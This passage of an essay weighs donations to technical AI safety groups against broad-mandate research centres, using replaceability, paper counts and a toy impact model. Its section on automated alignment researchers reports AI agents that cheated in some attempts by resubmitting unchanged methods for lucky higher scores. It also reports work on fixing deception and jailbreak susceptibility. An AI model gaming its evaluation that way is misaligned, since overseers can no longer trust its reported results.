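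Together, these views favour a theoretical technical group over a broad-mandate centre that writes about strategy. But Larks gave no figures for his view of strategy papers, which he called a suspicion, and it is easy to mistake centre-funded papers for ones that would have appeared anyway. Many of the strategy papers he reviewed in 2020 came from FHI and CSER, which paid researchers salaries that let them write. His suspicion is more convincing for a blog post that a machine learning researcher writes at the weekend than for a year-long study of international institutions.

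Averages can also mislead. Flint agrees that useful writing on strategy is rare, but he considers some of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's early strategic work extremely important. If a handful of pieces have most of the value, the evaluator needs to know whether anyone else would have written those few, and it matters much less that the other 95% were replaceable.

The argument about theory also has a weakness, because other people may leave a subject alone either because they are overlooking something or because they have looked and don't think it will lead anywhere. A paper that nobody else would have written still has no impact if it is useless. Larks acknowledged that theoretical work requires much more faith in untestable arguments, and in 2018 he wrote that he didn't know how to weigh it against applied work.

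Larks's argument therefore distinguishes between technical groups, as well as between those groups and broad centres. In 2018 he thought that donors who favoured applied work would be more likely to choose CHAI, and those who favoured theory would be more likely to choose MIRI. In a 2020 research agenda that Larks reviewed, Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued that profit-seeking companies are more likely to solve the problem of making one AI system do what its user wants than the problems that arise when many systems and people interact. On that view, replaceability also depends on the topic, so some of a technical group's work could be highly replaceable while the rest is hardly replaceable at all.

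The argument most clearly favoured MIRI until MIRI turned to policy and public communication. A donor in 2026 who finds the argument convincing would need to find out who still does theoretical research, because MIRI's old reputation for it is weak evidence of what the next grant would fund.

### Arguments for broad-mandate centres

The best-supported argument on the other side is that AI companies have their own reasons to do much of what technical groups do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) describe three in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*: safer systems help a company's reputation with customers and recruits, some research helps it comply with regulations, and some makes its products more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a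 safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful.

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about understanding what happens inside a model. A technical group working on either topic would have joined many well-funded researchers in the same area.

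The same study supports a reply on behalf of technical groups. It identified three areas where the companies had published little and seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to do so:

- building small examples of misbehaving models in order to test remedies on them
- studying the risks from interactions between AI systems
- designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs

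A technical group that concentrated on these areas in 2024 would have been much harder to replace than one working on human feedback. But this information is two years old, and companies' interests change quickly. Companies also keep some research private, so an outside group still helps everyone else when it publishes a method that a company has discovered but not shared.

Broad-mandate centres could make a similar case about the subjects companies neglect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias in systems already in use. The paper also found gaps in research on healthcare, finance and persuasive features, among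 others. These subjects suit a centre whose staff include lawyers and social scientists better than they suit MIRI.

However, a given centre may not be able to fill a gap in the research. The companies hold much of the data about how people use their systems, and Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to it. A donor who cares only about human extinction also may not mind that a subject like copyright is neglected.

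Another argument for broad centres is that some of their money would not otherwise have gone to AI safety. The Leverhulme Trust might have spent LCFI's £10 million on something unrelated to AI, so its grant probably diverted much less money from other safety work than an Open Philanthropy grant would have. This isn't true of all their money, since Jaan Tallinn, who gave CSER its seed funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both had other safety projects to support.

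A centre's university standing helps it reach some people whom an independent technical group would struggle to reach. A minister may agree to meet a Cambridge professor, and a philosopher or engineer may be willing to join a university centre but not a small non-profit. This advantage is greater over MIRI than over CHAI, which belongs to Berkeley. Larks thought CHAI engaged with academics outside AI safety better than many other organizations did.

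Academic standing also has drawbacks. In 2021 Larks reviewed a paper by FHI researchers and others that, according to an accompanying blog post, was about AI systems developing goals of their own during training. The academic version never used the usual term for such systems. Larks thought this made the paper's significance much harder to see, and he wondered whether the peer reviewers were responsible.

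It is also unclear whom an organization most needs to persuade. Larks believed that governments follow expert opinion on technical subjects, so no useful AI policy would pass until leading machine learning researchers agreed on it. If so, a technical group that wins over those researchers may do more for policy than a centre that briefs officials. The 2023 summit partly fits his view, because hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction risk only days before Sunak announced the summit. But the government still needed people who could turn that concern into a summit programme.

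### Company teams and the growth of the field

Much has changed since Larks's last review in 2021, including the number of people doing safety work at companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She calls the investment in these roles a rounding error beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

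That is a reasonable criticism of the companies, but it doesn't show that outside groups are hard to replace. A few hundred company researchers could duplicate much of the work of an outside group of 20, even if they made up a tiny share of the companies' staff. Whether they would do so depends on what they work on, which a headcount doesn't show. They may be fully occupied with testing the next product.

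Company teams have also hired from the organizations they might replace. Rohin Shah, whose newsletter Larks considered one of CHAI's best contributions, left for DeepMind around the end of 2020. If CHAI trained some of the people who could now do its work, it deserves some credit for being easier to replace. This credit belongs in an estimate of the difference CHAI has made, but a donor considering the next grant can take the company teams as given.

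By one rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on other safety work, including policy. Such counts are least reliable for broad-mandate centres, because the person counting has to guess how much of each centre's work concerns AI safety.

Publications have also grown quickly, though estimates of the rate vary. *Whose Safety?* (2026) and *Brainrot* (2026) cover papers at academic AI venues. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a much larger collection of articles and a very broad definition of safety.

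| Count | Growth in safety papers | Share of AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| *Whose Safety?* | 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 | 0.5% to 6.4% |
| *Brainrot* | About 600 in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025 | 9% to 12% |
| ETO | Up 312% between 2018 and 2023 | About 2% |

By any of these counts, a technical paper has many more potential substitutes than it had in 2020. The venues that *Whose Safety?* covers accepted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. In 2025 alone, they accepted more than three times as many as Riedel and Deibel included in their comparison of organizations.

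But most of the new papers may not substitute for a particular group's work. According to *Whose Safety?*, safety research relies on benchmarks and studies of models' internal workings, and rarely uses evidence from people, audits or deployed systems. The growth in papers therefore makes another benchmark easier to replace, but does much less to make a new theory of how AI agents reason or a study of how a hospital uses AI replaceable.

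How easily a broad-mandate centre's work could be replaced depends largely on the topic. *Whose Safety?* also found 1,213 papers on AI ethics in 2025, so an ethics paper from LCFI has many potential substitutes too. But *Brainrot* found only ten papers, out of about 18,000 in 2025, on threats to people's thinking and mental health, such as losing skills or becoming addicted. A centre that studied these threats would be hard to replace, whatever value a donor put on the work.

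### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, a study from Anthropic showed that AI systems might replace some technical research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to users' mistaken beliefs) and giving in to prompts designed to get around safeguards. All ten faults already had public benchmarks.

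Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the new model, and all five agents could see the score before their next attempts. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

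The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had not targeted and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20% on average.

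The contest favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. So Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They paid the researchers $150 an hour. An agent cost about $4 an hour, but that covers only the use of Claude and not the hardware for training.

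Even so, a technical group that wants money in 2026 to find training fixes for well-known faults should expect donors to ask why a company couldn't automate the work. In 30 further runs, agents that started with a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. Companies also have an obvious use for these methods. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

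We can learn much less from the study about other technical research. The title of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the important qualification "well-characterized". The agents needed a benchmark to improve on, so people still had to notice each fault and find a way to measure it before the agents could work on it.

The agents also depended on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one technique published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research in a single test run, the agents closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%. A group that invents a new technique might therefore gain influence from automation, because agents could quickly apply it to many models.

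Theoretical work is the least affected so far, since no benchmark can show whether a theory of superintelligent agents is right. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to check. This limit might change, though. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported on using language models to study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, one of the harder problems in the field. For now, the evidence points to a wider gap between applied research and theory than Larks saw.

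Replaceability also depends on whether others would do the work, even if they could. A company might never run its agents on a fault that doesn't trouble its customers. People would also still have to check the results, since Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The study didn't test whether AI could write a strategy paper or advise a minister, so it gives no reason to revise estimates of how replaceable a broad-mandate centre is.

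### Two centres costing £1 million a year

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much these arguments matter to the ranking. A technical group and a broad-mandate centre each cost £1 million a year. The group produces 10 units of safety research, and the centre produces 6 units of research relevant to AI safety, along with work on other subjects, which the evaluator doesn't value.

Others would have produced some of that research with their own money. This share, called replaceability, is r_T for the group and r_B for the centre. Without the two organizations, 90% of the group's money and 30% of the centre's would have funded other safety work, at 5 units per £1 million. Funding displacement is therefore 4.5 units for the group and 1.5 for the centre. There is also a probability p that the centre's work that year was decisive for a field-wide shift worth 100 units.

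The expected counterfactual impacts are:

Technical group: 10(1 − r_T) − 4.5

Broad-mandate centre: 6(1 − r_B) + 100p − 1.5

Suppose the evaluator starts with Larks's view that others would write many of the strategy papers anyway but little of the theory, and sees no chance that the centre was decisive. The first row shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one assumption:

| Assumptions | Technical group | Broad-mandate centre |
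|---|---|---|
| r_T = 0.2, r_B = 0.5, p = 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| r_T raised to 0.7 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| p raised to 0.03 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The technical group scores higher under the initial assumptions. The centre scores higher if the group does applied research that companies would mostly have done themselves. A score of −1.5 means that the group's money would have done more good elsewhere, not that its research is harmful. The centre also scores higher if it had a 3% chance of being decisive, even if its papers are no better. The ranking changes when r_T passes 0.4 or when p passes 0.02.

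Larks's suspicion about strategy papers matters too. If others would have produced only a sixth of the centre's work instead of half, the centre would also score 3.5 and the two would tie. An evaluator can see the effect of all three inputs by subtracting the centre's score from the group's:

1 − 10r_T + 6r_B − 100p

One percentage point of p therefore matters as much as ten percentage points of r_T. As a result, a centre's supporters can rank the centre higher by assuming a chance of influencing governments and researchers that is too small for anyone to check.

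The model's assumption that only the centre can tip a field-wide shift works in the centre's favour. The group might tip one too. MIRI's ideas reached mainstream researchers through other people's writing, and CHAI may have changed how computer scientists think about AI's goals. If the group also has a 3% chance of tipping a shift, it scores 6.5 to the centre's 4.5 and is again 2 units ahead.

Automation would make disagreements about the technical group's replaceability matter more. Suppose that AI agents double what £1 million buys, both at the group and at the other safety projects its donors might have funded, but don't help the centre. With the other assumptions as in the first row, the group scores 20 × 0.8 − 9 = 7 and the centre scores 3 − 3 = 0. Raising r_T to 0.7 lowers the group's score to −3, a drop of 10 units, compared with 5 without automation.

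### When the donor brings the money

The displacement figures apply to money that the two organizations already receive, so the scores measure how much good each did by existing for a year. A donor with a new £1 million has to make a different comparison, because the same money would go to whichever organization they chose.

Suppose she would otherwise give the money to other safety work worth 5 units, and that either organization would produce as much with it as with its current £1 million. She should deduct 5 units from both. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, the group scores 8 − 5 = 3 and the centre scores 3 − 5 = −2. To match the group, the centre now needs a 5% chance of being decisive instead of 2%, or r_T has to reach 0.7 instead of 0.4.

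Funding from outside AI safety is a good argument that founding a centre was worthwhile, but not that a safety donor should give to it. It would strengthen the case for donating only if the donor's gift attracted more outside money. LCFI might make that case in 2026 if a contribution towards its AI safety work persuaded a general academic funder to replace part of the Leverhulme grant.

### How well anyone can estimate the inputs

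Small errors are enough to reverse the ranking, and evaluators can't rule them out. The group's lead in the first row disappears if it produces 7.5 units instead of 10. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work at length in 2016, yet changed its judgement within about a year, largely because of one further reviewer. An evaluator with fewer resources probably couldn't estimate the value of a group's research to within 25%.

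Replaceability is no easier to estimate. To tell 0.2 from 0.4, an evaluator would have to know whether others would have done a fifth or two-fifths of the group's work. Steinhardt and Riedel disagreed about this even for a single paper. Comparing applicants who narrowly won safety grants with those who narrowly missed out would help, but there are far fewer such applicants than in the NIH study, and the field changes so fast that results from 2021 might not apply in 2026.

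The chance that a centre is decisive in a given year, p, is the hardest to estimate. If historians had records of five centres over ten years, or 50 centre-years, and knew with certainty which of those were decisive, their chance of finding exactly one would be 31% if p is 1% and 34% if p is 3%. Finding one would therefore barely help them tell which value is right, though the difference decides the ranking in the model. Finding none would favour 1%, but only by a factor of about three.

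In practice, historians would have to argue over whether each success was decisive at all, as the evidence about *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference showed. Forecasters are not precise enough either. Open Philanthropy's lowest estimates were about 6 percentage points too low on average, three times the 2-point difference between the group and the centre.

Even a perfect estimate of p would not be enough to compare the centre with the technical group, because the centre's expected value is p multiplied by the value of the shift. The tie at 2% assumes a shift worth 100 units. If the shift is worth 1,000, the centre needs only a 0.2% chance to tie, and if it is worth 20, the centre needs 10%. Evaluators who disagree about what governments can do about AI could easily differ that much in how they value the shift.

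Trying a range of values is more informative. Suppose an evaluator with r_B at 0.5 thinks that r_T could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 and p anywhere from 0 to 3%. The result ranges from a lead of 3 units for the group to a lead of 5 for the centre. She can narrow the range by asking about the particular posts the money would fund. The August 2026 study is a good reason to choose a high r_T if the group would hire someone to find training fixes for sycophancy, but little reason to change her estimate if it would hire a theorist.

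### Work that does harm

The model so far includes only useful work, but safety research can also do harm. RLHF made chatbots more useful and so more profitable, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might consider that a harm. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between research that makes AI safer and research that makes it more capable.

The harm has to be measured against its own baseline. Suppose the technical group's research does 3 units of harm by speeding up AI development. If companies would have caused 80% of that harm anyway, the group is responsible for only 0.6 units, and its score falls from 3.5 to 2.9. If they would have caused only 20% of it, the group loses 2.4 units and scores 1.1, less than the centre's 1.5. High replaceability therefore reduces both an organization's credit for useful work and its blame for harmful work. The replaceable share of the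 harm can differ from that of the benefit, even within one project, because companies are more eager to copy the part that makes products better.

A broad-mandate centre can do harm if it succeeds in changing policy. Larks feared that attempts to influence governments directly would turn AI researchers against safety rules, much as some scientists resent restrictions on genetically modified food. He also thought that regulation had basically ended progress in nuclear power and that this had greatly harmed the climate. In the model, a harmful shift has a negative value. If the centre has a 3% chance of being decisive for a shift worth 100 units and a 2% chance of being decisive for one worth -100, its influence adds only 1 unit. Its score is then 2.5, below the group's 3.5, though it scored higher than the group when only the 3% chance was counted.

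Either kind of organization might also do harm by making the field grow. Flint thinks adding researchers usually makes deep work harder, because most people struggle to ignore the mess that builds up in a large field. He is happy to help anyone who sincerely wants to contribute, but he objects to using prestige to attract people. A commenter replied that someone at MIRI had told her he hardly read other people's work, so more papers wouldn't bother him. If the whole field produces 500 units a year, an organization whose recruits made everyone else 1% less productive would reduce the field's output by 5 units, which is more than either organization scores in the table, though nobody could detect a 1% change.

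The projects that would otherwise have received the money can also do harm. If they are worth only 3 units per £1 million once their harms are subtracted, funding displacement falls to 2.7 units for the technical group and 0.9 for the centre. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, the group then scores 5.3 and the centre 2.1. The group gains more because more of its money would have gone to those projects.
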